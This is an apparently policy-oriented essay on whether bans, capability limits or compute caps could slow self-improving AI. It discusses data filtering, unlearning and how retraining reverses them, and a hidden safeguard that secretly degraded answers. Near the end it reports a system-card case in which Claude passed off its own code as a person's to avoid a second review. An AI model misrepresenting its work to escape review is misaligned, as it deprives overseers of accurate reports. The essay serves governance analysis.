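Newer projects continue the pattern. *Monkey King Bang* (2026) describes a single model for DNA, proteins, molecules, weather and other scientific data. The model's final training stage ran on 288 chips in 36 machines. *dnaHNet* (2026) reports training more than 100 DNA models to find the best balance between model size and the amount of training data, using a method borrowed from language model research.

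Frontier language models remain distinctive mostly in their scale, the preparation of their text, and the training that turns a text predictor into a useful agent. Even that training is spreading to models for other sciences. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that developers make some biology models by training a language model further on biology, sometimes with reinforcement learning.

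### Do other sciences feed back into AI?

Work on AI for biology has already produced new machine learning research. Evo 2, a genomics model with 40 billion parameters, came with a new network design, StripedHyena 2. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the design trains 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an optimised Transformer at that size. The paper, whose co-authors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, also presents new code for the chips and new methods for dividing long sequences among them.

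The faster training should carry over to text, since a chip does the same arithmetic whatever the letters stand for, but the gain in quality might not. Ku and colleagues compared versions of the design on DNA, where it predicted the next letter better than a Transformer did, and they note that very few new designs have consistently improved large language models. Still, if an AI had invented StripedHyena 2 while working on a genome, a rule that exempted biology would have allowed a possible improvement in AI training.

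Neuroscience improves AI less directly and more slowly. The design of image-recognition networks drew partly on studies of cats' visual systems in the 1950s and 1960s, and decades passed before those networks became useful. AI that predicts the activity of a zebrafish's brain might one day help explain how animals learn from so few examples. But someone would still have to turn that explanation into a training method and test it, which is AI research. A ban that covers this step doesn't also need to cover neuroscience or, for the same reason, most mathematics.

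Hardware is different because a better chip speeds up AI research without anyone finding a better training method. The test that holds staff and chips fixed puts hardware outside the loop, but a government may want to slow the hardware route as well. Its ban could then cover AI chip design, as the MIRI treaty does, and leave the rest of materials science alone. A new semiconductor material needs years of development and production in one of a few advanced factories before it affects AI. Those factories are much easier to watch than every materials laboratory, and most new materials have nothing to do with chips.

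### Three ways to draw the line

A ban could allow only specialized systems. It could allow general models but keep them from doing machine learning research. Or it could keep them only from developing frontier language models, as Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 aim to do.

| Work | Specialized systems only | No machine learning research | No frontier language model development |
|---|---|---|---|
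| Forecasting hurricanes with an existing model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mythos 5 designing drugs with existing protein tools | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mythos 5 training its cell-matching model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A general model helping to train a protein model the size of ESM3 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on whether the rule covers distributed training for biology |
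| Agents running five-minute language-model experiments | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on whether small tests count as frontier development |

**Allowing only specialized systems** would hurt science the most. Researchers would keep their forecasts and protein structures but lose AI help with reading, programming, planning and running several tools together. In return, no permitted system could do much AI research. But "specialized" is hard to define. A language model with extra training in biology has a specialized purpose but may still be able to write training code. *Monkey King Bang* covers so many sciences that "specialized" hardly describes it. A regulator would have to judge systems by what they can do, and much of the measurement problem would return.

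If general AI models could not do machine learning research, scientists could still use them for drug design, generating hypotheses, ordinary programming and running existing models. They would lose AI help in building new models, a serious loss in genomics, epidemiology and any other field with large datasets. There is also no clear boundary between statistics and machine learning. Fitting a straight line to a patient's blood pressure readings is harmless, but it shares many steps with training a neural network on data from a million patients.

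Anthropic's experience with biology suggests what a broad exclusion would be like. To prevent misuse, the company released Fable 5 in June with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut these interruptions by about 85%, mainly by allowing everyday health questions, education and more clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Developers could probably refine a machine learning exclusion just as quickly to allow simple statistics. The cell-matching model would be much harder to exempt, because its value to science and its value as AI research come from the same skills.

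Under this design, AI would still contribute to machine learning research, mainly through ordinary coding, which the design permits. People at AI companies could make the machine learning decisions themselves and leave the rest of the work to AI.

**General models without frontier language model development.** This restriction would leave nearly all of science unaffected. Anthropic gives pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design as examples of what its restrictions target, and expects the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected. If the rule covered distributed training for any purpose, the main scientific loss would be large biology models. If it covered only training on text, a company could have AI improve its software for training models on DNA, then use the same software to train language models.

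Sparing most AI research is the main drawback for a ban meant to weaken the self-improvement loop. Anthropic introduced the restrictions for Fable 5's users, mostly to avoid speeding up other developers. A ban would have to bind a company's own researchers too, and even then it would allow AI to design small experiments, interpret the results and write most of the code. If the forbidden tasks made up 20% of a frontier laboratory's work, AI could still make its research up to five times as fast by speeding up the rest. A company could also train a model to be a better AI researcher without giving it any language-model tasks, by rewarding it for scientific machine learning, such as building better predictors of proteins or epidemics.

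Excluding machine learning research is the only one of the three options that both lets scientists keep using general models and removes a large part of what AI contributes to the self-improvement loop. It would hinder science less if the rule licensed particular scientific projects. Anthropic already gives verified life scientists access to its models with looser biology restrictions. A regulator could similarly let a genomics laboratory use AI to train a model of agreed size on agreed data. The laboratory might still discover a better way to train networks, so the licence would need to limit who may use such a discovery. That limit would be hard to reconcile with the usual scientific practice of publishing methods.

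## Can research ability be held down by withholding data, training tasks or access?

Excluding machine learning research from general models would let scientists keep much of what they use, but only if developers can exclude it. Developers could limit the capability by withholding text and practice tasks or by erasing the skill after training. They could instead limit its use, leaving the skill in the model but restricting what people can do with it.

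No published experiment seems to have tried a capability limit on AI research itself. Part of the reason is cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, so researchers tend to use small models. These models can learn enough medicine to answer questions about it, but they are too weak to do AI research, so there would be little research ability to remove. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to remove knowledge of biology, medicine and hacking from models. Use limits have a direct example, since Anthropic restricted help with AI development in Claude Fable 5.

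### Removing papers and code from the training text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so a developer could start by removing machine learning papers, training code and discussions of both from the pretraining data. The model would still learn to program, but its data would no longer cover how to set up a training run or what usually makes one fail.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld biology data that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words such as "pathogen", which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final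 stage and keep those it classified as harmless, which nearly halved the share removed there. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology, with no measurable loss in their other abilities. On biology questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The protection largely held even after O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text over 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

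This is strong evidence of protection against someone who downloads a model to misuse it. It is weaker evidence of protection against an AI company that wants to restore its models' research ability, because each of these attacks used only two chips for about 17 hours, and a company could use far more.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training against the unwanted subject, medicine, during pretraining. Their models were smaller, with up to about a billion parameters. They removed the fifth of the text most related to medicine. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. To see how long the effect would last, they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

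The table gives their results for the largest models. The last two columns show how much worse each model did on medical and biology questions than an unfiltered model, before any attempt to restore the knowledge.

| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Added error, medicine | Added error, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
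| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much training as undoing filtering alone. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, it took only three times as much, so the method may work even better in larger models. But undoing it in the billion-parameter model took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

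Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens here but held up through 300 million in the biology experiment, probably in large part because the tests were different. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required particular facts. To find out how durable a limit is, a regulator would need to test the model on AI research tasks, not on how well it predicts machine learning papers.

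### Leaving AI research out of the practice tasks

Limiting reinforcement learning would mean withholding practice tasks such as speeding up a training run, choosing training text or reproducing a machine learning paper. Researchers are already building such tasks in bulk. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), for example, trains machine learning research agents on automatically generated environments.

Practice tasks should be easier to police than web text, because a developer has to build or buy them on purpose. But if software generates them by the thousand, an inspector would have to examine that software as well as a sample of the tasks.

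The best evidence of how much withholding data lowers a model's ability comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Before releasing the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

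The cut therefore removed 9.5 of the 57 points the new model would have gained, about a sixth. This fraction somewhat understates the effect, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. In log-odds, the scale METR uses to calculate time horizons, the cut removed about 27% of the gain. By either measure, most of the improvement in hacking came from training that Moonshot kept.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The base had already learned whatever K3's pretraining text contained about hacking, so the case shows what happens when a developer withholds material late in training. Filtering the material from the beginning might have limited the model's hacking ability more.

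It also suggests that practice on ordinary coding carries over to hacking. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. AI research is at least as close to ordinary coding as hacking is, so leaving out AI research tasks would probably also limit research ability only partly.

A partial effect could still matter if the loop were only slightly too strong. If withholding tasks removed 27% of each new model's gain in research ability, a loop with a strength of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9 and fade by itself, but a loop with a strength of 1.5 would fall only to 1.1 and keep accelerating. The 27% comes from a hacking test, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for AI research. A developer could measure the right figure by giving two copies of one pretrained model the same further training, leaving the AI research tasks out for one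 copy, and comparing how well the two design experiments. This would be fairly cheap because reusing the pretrained model avoids the most expensive stage.

### Erasing the skill afterwards

Unlearning is an attempt to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data. One method trains the model so that the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while its responses to other subjects stay the same. This would be the most convenient limit for an AI company, which could apply it to models it already has.

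Unlearning is also the easiest method to reverse. In the medical experiment, adding unlearning to filtering raised the number of tokens needed to undo the limit only from 100,000 to 150,000. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related method, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. A customer who adapted the model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

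Unlearning also seems to face a theoretical obstacle. Ideally, it would produce a model identical to one retrained without the unwanted data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that efficient methods that use only the data to be forgotten can't do this in general, because their result depends on the order in which the model learned things. The problem applies to modern models because they are trained in several stages.

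Circuit breaking has one advantage over filtering, in that it can keep a model from using information supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the biology that filtering had removed and gave the models a passage containing each answer. Models with only filtering did well because they could use the passage, but models with circuit breaking did not, whether or not their training text had also been filtered. No combination of methods withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

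### Why machine learning would be harder to remove than biology

Machine learning material is hard to filter out of training data because it is hard to tell from other text. The word "pathogen" is a fairly good sign that a document is about disease, but machine learning terms such as "model", "training", "layer" and "loss" also appear in documents on unrelated subjects. A classifier would do better than a list of words, but much machine learning code is ordinary Python that loads data, runs a calculation and saves the result. A filter strict enough to catch most of this code would also remove a good deal of statistics, data analysis and general software.

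The medical experiment gives some idea of the damage to related subjects. Filtering individual tokens added about a third as much error in biology as in medicine. With suppression during pretraining, the proportion fell to about a seventh, which is encouraging. However, the subjects closest to machine learning include programming and the data analysis that other sciences need.

The knowledge that a filter removes is also easy to put back, since most of it is public. A user could paste papers into the prompt or let an agent search for them. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for about 100 papers of 10,000 tokens each. A frontier laboratory's most valuable methods are unpublished, so filtering web data would not affect them, and the laboratory's agents can read them in its own code and documents.

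Much of being a good AI researcher depends on general skills rather than this kind of knowledge. These skills include noticing when an improvement is no larger than random variation, and keeping track of a project for weeks. A model can learn them from physics, software engineering or business plans, and apply them to machine learning once it has read an introduction to the field.

The best counterargument is that an expert's judgement comes from thousands of examples, and reading 100 papers before starting work is a poor substitute. If so, a filtered model might run experiments competently but choose them badly. That would be useful, because people would still choose the research directions. The biology experiments don't show whether this would happen, because they tested models on answering questions, not on doing research.

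O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for a filtered model's ability to read material left out of its training. A company hosting the model could give trusted users access to a database of that material. If the withheld subject were machine learning, a genomics laboratory with a licence could get the model and the database, while other customers would get the model alone.

### What Anthropic withheld from Fable 5's users

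Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to detect requests about several dangerous subjects. When a classifier detected a request about hacking or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user could see the switch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard.

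Anthropic treated the development of frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would still answer requests about, for example, building a pretraining pipeline or designing an AI chip, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers worse without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the methods from the system card, the technical document published with the model. Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or adjust a small number of its parameters.

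The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could have seriously restricted those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weaker answers. The share would be lower if they were heavy users, as AI developers tend to be.

Anthropic feared that it might speed up developers who would build systems as dangerous as its own but with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that a technical restriction would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

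Anthropic hid the restriction so that users would have nothing to probe. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rephrasing a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that it could therefore target the hidden version more narrowly and ship it quickly, with very few false positives.

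### The protest and the change

Researchers found the passage within hours, and it drew fierce criticism. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a worry that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities or rely on it for public-interest research.

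Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, made the fullest case in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict hacking and biology openly, even if the filters were annoying, but called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier for AI development, as it did for the other subjects, if it really regarded AI development as a safety risk. To Lambert, the inconsistency made the measure look like a way to protect Anthropic's market position.

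Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic gave in and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. Developers using Fable 5's programming interface would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic warned that the change might block more harmless requests, at least at first. Lambert welcomed the quick response but thought it did not fully restore trust.

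The critics were right on the narrow issue of secrecy. A researcher who asks for help with a training run and gets a deliberately poor answer may conclude that the method doesn't work. A hidden limit would also confuse anyone enforcing a ban, because an outside evaluator who found that Fable 5 was bad at AI research couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had suppressed it. Hidden limits may be harder to evade, and a regulator could tell evaluators about them in confidence, but only if the company told the regulator first.

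Openness also makes probing easier. And sending people to another model works only if the replacement is worse at the forbidden task. Opus 4.8 was clearly the weaker model in June. But the system card specified the most recent Opus model as the fallback, and by the autumn that was Opus 5.5, which came first in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design, ahead of Fable 5.1. If the rule still worked as written, a user whose request set off the classifier might have received a better research designer than the one Anthropic was withholding. Designing experiments on one chip is different from building a frontier training system, but a fallback chosen for its general rank would not reliably limit research ability.

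### The developer's own research

Other objections would have applied even if the restriction had been visible from the start. One was that Anthropic's researchers went on using the model for AI research. The system card describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release, including to investigate new ways of steering a model's behaviour.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that this was backwards. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. The frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no company would gain a dangerous lead. Howard offered this as what a company should do if it believed its own warnings, and does not himself want to slow AI down.

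Unlike the Fable 5 restriction, Howard's proposal would bind the company furthest ahead. But the frontier could still advance. A close rival could use the leader's model to build a better one. The rival would then become the leader and have to stop, but a third company could do the same. Progress would probably be slower than if the leader could use its own model.

According to Goldman, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. A limit that a company applies only to its competitors will invite this suspicion, though whether a ban would concentrate power is a larger question. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, objected on behalf of people who use AI to work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

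Mowshowitz partly defended Anthropic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that the company had legitimate reasons, whether safety, competition or both, for not wanting others to develop frontier models with its best system, and that the serious mistake was hiding it.

The restriction could have weakened the recursive loop somewhat. In Burtsev's model, laboratories reinforce each other's progress partly through access to the same AI models, and keeping Fable 5 from rivals would weaken that connection. It would not affect the loop inside Anthropic, and rivals also had strong models of their own.

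The restriction's status in Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes the difference between them as mainly a matter of biology and cybersecurity. Neither description mentions AI development. That is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the classifier, because the June launch post also left AI development out of its list of restricted subjects, while the system card included it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are still the same underlying model, so the safeguards that separate them limit its use rather than its capability.

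### Whom each measure binds

In the experiments on filtering and unlearning, the developer is the defender and someone else is the attacker. Under a ban on self-improving AI, the developer has the most to gain from getting round the limit, and it also holds the data, the chips and the model's parameters.

| Measure | Customers of a hosted model | People who download the model | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
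| Filtering the training text | Partly bound, but they can supply papers in the prompt | Partly bound, but they can also retrain the model | Not bound if it keeps an unfiltered model |
| Withholding practice tasks | Partly bound, but related skills carry over | Partly bound, but they can add the practice | Not bound if it trains another version |
| Unlearning | Bound if they can't retrain the model | Hardly bound | Not bound |
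| Classifiers on requests | Bound, except when a request slips through | Not bound, because they can run the model without the classifier | Not bound unless its own staff's requests go through them |

None of these measures binds the developer unless something else forces it to comply. Moonshot, for example, trained its model without the cuts as well, so it had a version that was better at hacking than the one it released. A law that tested only released models would miss that version. To catch it, the law would have to cover every model a company trains above some size, including those it never releases.

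A law based on capability limits would also have to ban the steps that restore the ability, such as further training on AI research or connecting the model to a library of machine learning papers. Inspectors could check the list of practice tasks and test the finished model, both as it is and after a fixed amount of retraining with papers supplied. That retraining would need to be far more than 17 hours on two chips, which is trivial for a frontier company.

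A limit on use is easier to write, because the law could require a company to put its own researchers' requests through the same classifiers as its customers'. It would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can examine a training run once but would have to monitor how staff and agents use a model for as long as it exists. They also could not rely on company logs alone. Anthropic's system card includes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. Inspectors would need records that neither the company nor its agents could alter, and a way to check them against the experiments run on the company's chips.

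Either kind of limit would have to apply to all frontier developers. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test, so anyone who found the trimmed Kimi model too weak could download a competitor's model that is better at hacking. Open-weight models need a capability limit because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers. For models that stay on a company's own computers, limiting internal use would slow the self-improvement loop more than limiting what customers can ask, and would not require first finding a way to remove machine-learning ability from a model that can program.

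## Would a cap on computing power work better?

Inspectors can check a compute cap by counting calculations, so they don't have to separate machine learning from programming or read the requests that a laboratory's staff send to their own models. But the caps that are easiest to check cover only a small part of AI research, and a cap that covered most of it would be about as hard to check as a limit on what AI may do.

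### What a cap could cover

AI research uses chips for final training runs, for experiments, and for running the AI models that do some of the work. Aguirre proposes that no more than 10^27 operations go into any model's output, and that no AI system run faster than 10^20 operations a second. Companies would have to report any model above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations a second. Aguirre equates the speed limit to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that speed, reaching the 10^27 limit would take 116 days. As of March 2025, nobody had trained a model using that many operations.

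Both limits apply to one AI system at a time. A company could run a thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each, which together equal one run at the cap, without having to report any of them.

Such a cap would miss most research, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute that year, according to documents shown to investors. Epoch AI compared that sum with the estimated cost of the final runs behind GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and other models of that period. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The share is approximate because the investor figures included projections for the end of the year.

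The pattern is similar at two Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The paper uses documents that both companies published before listing on the stock exchange. A cap would count operations rather than spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of operations because experiments leave chips idle more often.

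Research spending can also grow while final training runs shrink. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, in a year when OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A cap on training compute set at GPT-4.5's level would not have affected GPT-5.

### Can AI labour replace chips?

A cap on experiments would slow research only if AI researchers couldn't make up for the missing chips. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function:

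Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour, whether by people or AI. All three are multiples of today's level. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and the substitution parameter ρ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of either sets an upper limit on the pace.

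Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through an example in which ρ is −0.2 and both weights are 0.5. Compute stays at today's level, so K is 1. As labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains:

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32

Unlimited AI labour could therefore make progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. A thousand times today's labour would make it 10 times as fast. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 2 times today's pace if ρ is −1, about 6 times if ρ is −0.4 and 1,024 times if ρ is −0.1, and there is no ceiling if ρ is zero.

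The ceiling is also proportional to compute, so cutting experimental compute to a tenth would lower it from 32 to 3.2. If labour stayed at today's level, unlimited chips couldn't raise the pace more than 32-fold either.

Nobody has a reliable value of ρ for AI research. Most estimates come from other industries, such as one of −0.4 for American manufacturing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They report elasticities of substitution, which equal 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace chips. If it is below 1, there is a ceiling, and software alone can't bring explosive growth unless ideas get easier to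 find. In that case, human researchers could bring it about without AI.

Two versions of the model produced opposite results. If research needs raw compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour replaces chips easily. If it needs experiments close in size to the best current AI models, the elasticity is −0.10. The best AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

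The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's breakdown for OpenAI implies that research compute was about nine times the compute used for final training runs. A constant error wouldn't change the elasticities, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would, and they warn that the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong for this reason. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The lower figure implies a ceiling, though that ceiling is more than 300 times today's pace if the weights are equal.

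### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Forethought argues that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates from other industries. In the studies behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

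Long-run studies find higher values of ρ as well, perhaps because industries eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Reorganising may take a manufacturer years, but fast AI researchers might do it in weeks.

Another objection is that research depends on experiments, and their number can grow even if the number of chips is capped. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the best models are informative. But the number of those that the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow down over that time. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require large experiments, although the number of researchers also grew and may have made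 up for some of the loss.

Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. It expects a shortage of chips to matter mainly in the later stages, but by its own formula the shortage could matter fairly early. The result depends on ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. With a thousand times today's labour, the pace would be 32 times today's if ρ were zero, but only 10 times if ρ were −0.2.

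### Do better algorithms depend on larger training runs?

A cap on final training runs could slow algorithmic progress even if it did not restrict experiments. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where this gain came from by training small models with and without particular innovations. At that scale, the innovations they tested made training only about eight times more efficient in total.

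Much of the rest seems to appear only at larger scale. The biggest change was the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to Transformers. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the size of notable models in 2023, the advantage is about 350 times. On a logarithmic scale, this change and a better rule for balancing model size against training data account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

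If future algorithms follow this pattern, a cap would limit the benefit from them. It would also make them harder to discover, because a breakthrough may look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, they extrapolated a long way, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they did not study the reasoning methods that came after 2023.

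Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If a cap holds T at 10, capability stops at 100 no matter how good the algorithms become.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is much less optimistic about caps. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Half would have been possible even under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

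These results are compatible. Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by value, and Gundlach and colleagues find that one or two can be worth more than all the rest. A method developed on eight chips may also need a far larger run before it shows a benefit.

Researchers would adapt to a cap too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. Under a lasting cap, companies would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories do now. Any slowdown might therefore be greatest in the cap's first few years.

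### How quickly a cap erodes

The usual estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, the same cap would allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much effective training after three years. The table also shows how far an agency would have to lower a cap of 10^27 operations to cancel the gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training under the same cap after three years | Cap that would cancel the gain |
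|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 3 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^24 |

Cunningham and colleagues take the lowest rate from Gundlach and colleagues' work on small pretraining runs. The highest rate is an estimate that covers every stage of development. A cap might slow the erosion, because part of the threefold rate seems to come from using the same algorithms in ever larger runs.

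Aguirre would lower the cap as algorithms improved, but accepts that a limit on computation might not stay useful for long. Each reduction would bring more developers under the cap. A cap of 3.7 × 10^25 operations is within the range that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and many more organisations can afford a run of that size than one of 10^27. Lowering the cap would also bring it closer to the computation used to train scientific models. If it fell threefold a year, it would reach the level of the protein model ESM3, which can't do AI research, in a little over six years.

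Limits on running AI also erode. If the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run triples each year, a tenfold cut in their computing power would be offset in about two years. A limit on the computing speed of large systems also does little to restrict a capable AI researcher that fits on one chip. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI.

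### Counting chips

Chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Aguirre points out that a single firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. A government can track chips from the factory in a way it can't track an idea or a file. It can also define a computing operation precisely, which nobody can yet do for AI research ability.

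The chips could help enforce a cap. Each could contain a secret key for signing messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that returns a signed reply within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the station that contacted it. Other built-in controls could limit the size of a cluster by blocking connections to chips outside an approved list, or switch a chip off once it had performed a licensed number of operations.

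But a cap that counted every chip in a country would burden a lot of harmless work. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a national cap would mainly affect other users. Limits on individual companies would be narrower. By Epoch AI's count, five laboratories were at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025.

### Would a cap on experiments do less harm?

A government could limit each frontier company's total research compute without limiting the compute it uses to serve customers. That would cover the experiments that a cap on training runs misses. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on running models. If a law had halved the research compute, OpenAI could have more than doubled the compute serving customers by using the freed chips for them. IFP's version of pacing would similarly move resources from the riskiest automated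 research to deployment and safety work.

Such a cap requires inspectors to tell research from service. IFP describes four methods that could help:

- Meters record a data centre's power use, from which inspectors infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure hardware inside the chips provides proof of how a company has used them.
- Inspectors re-run a small sample of the work and check that the results match.
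- A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the company has kept to the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

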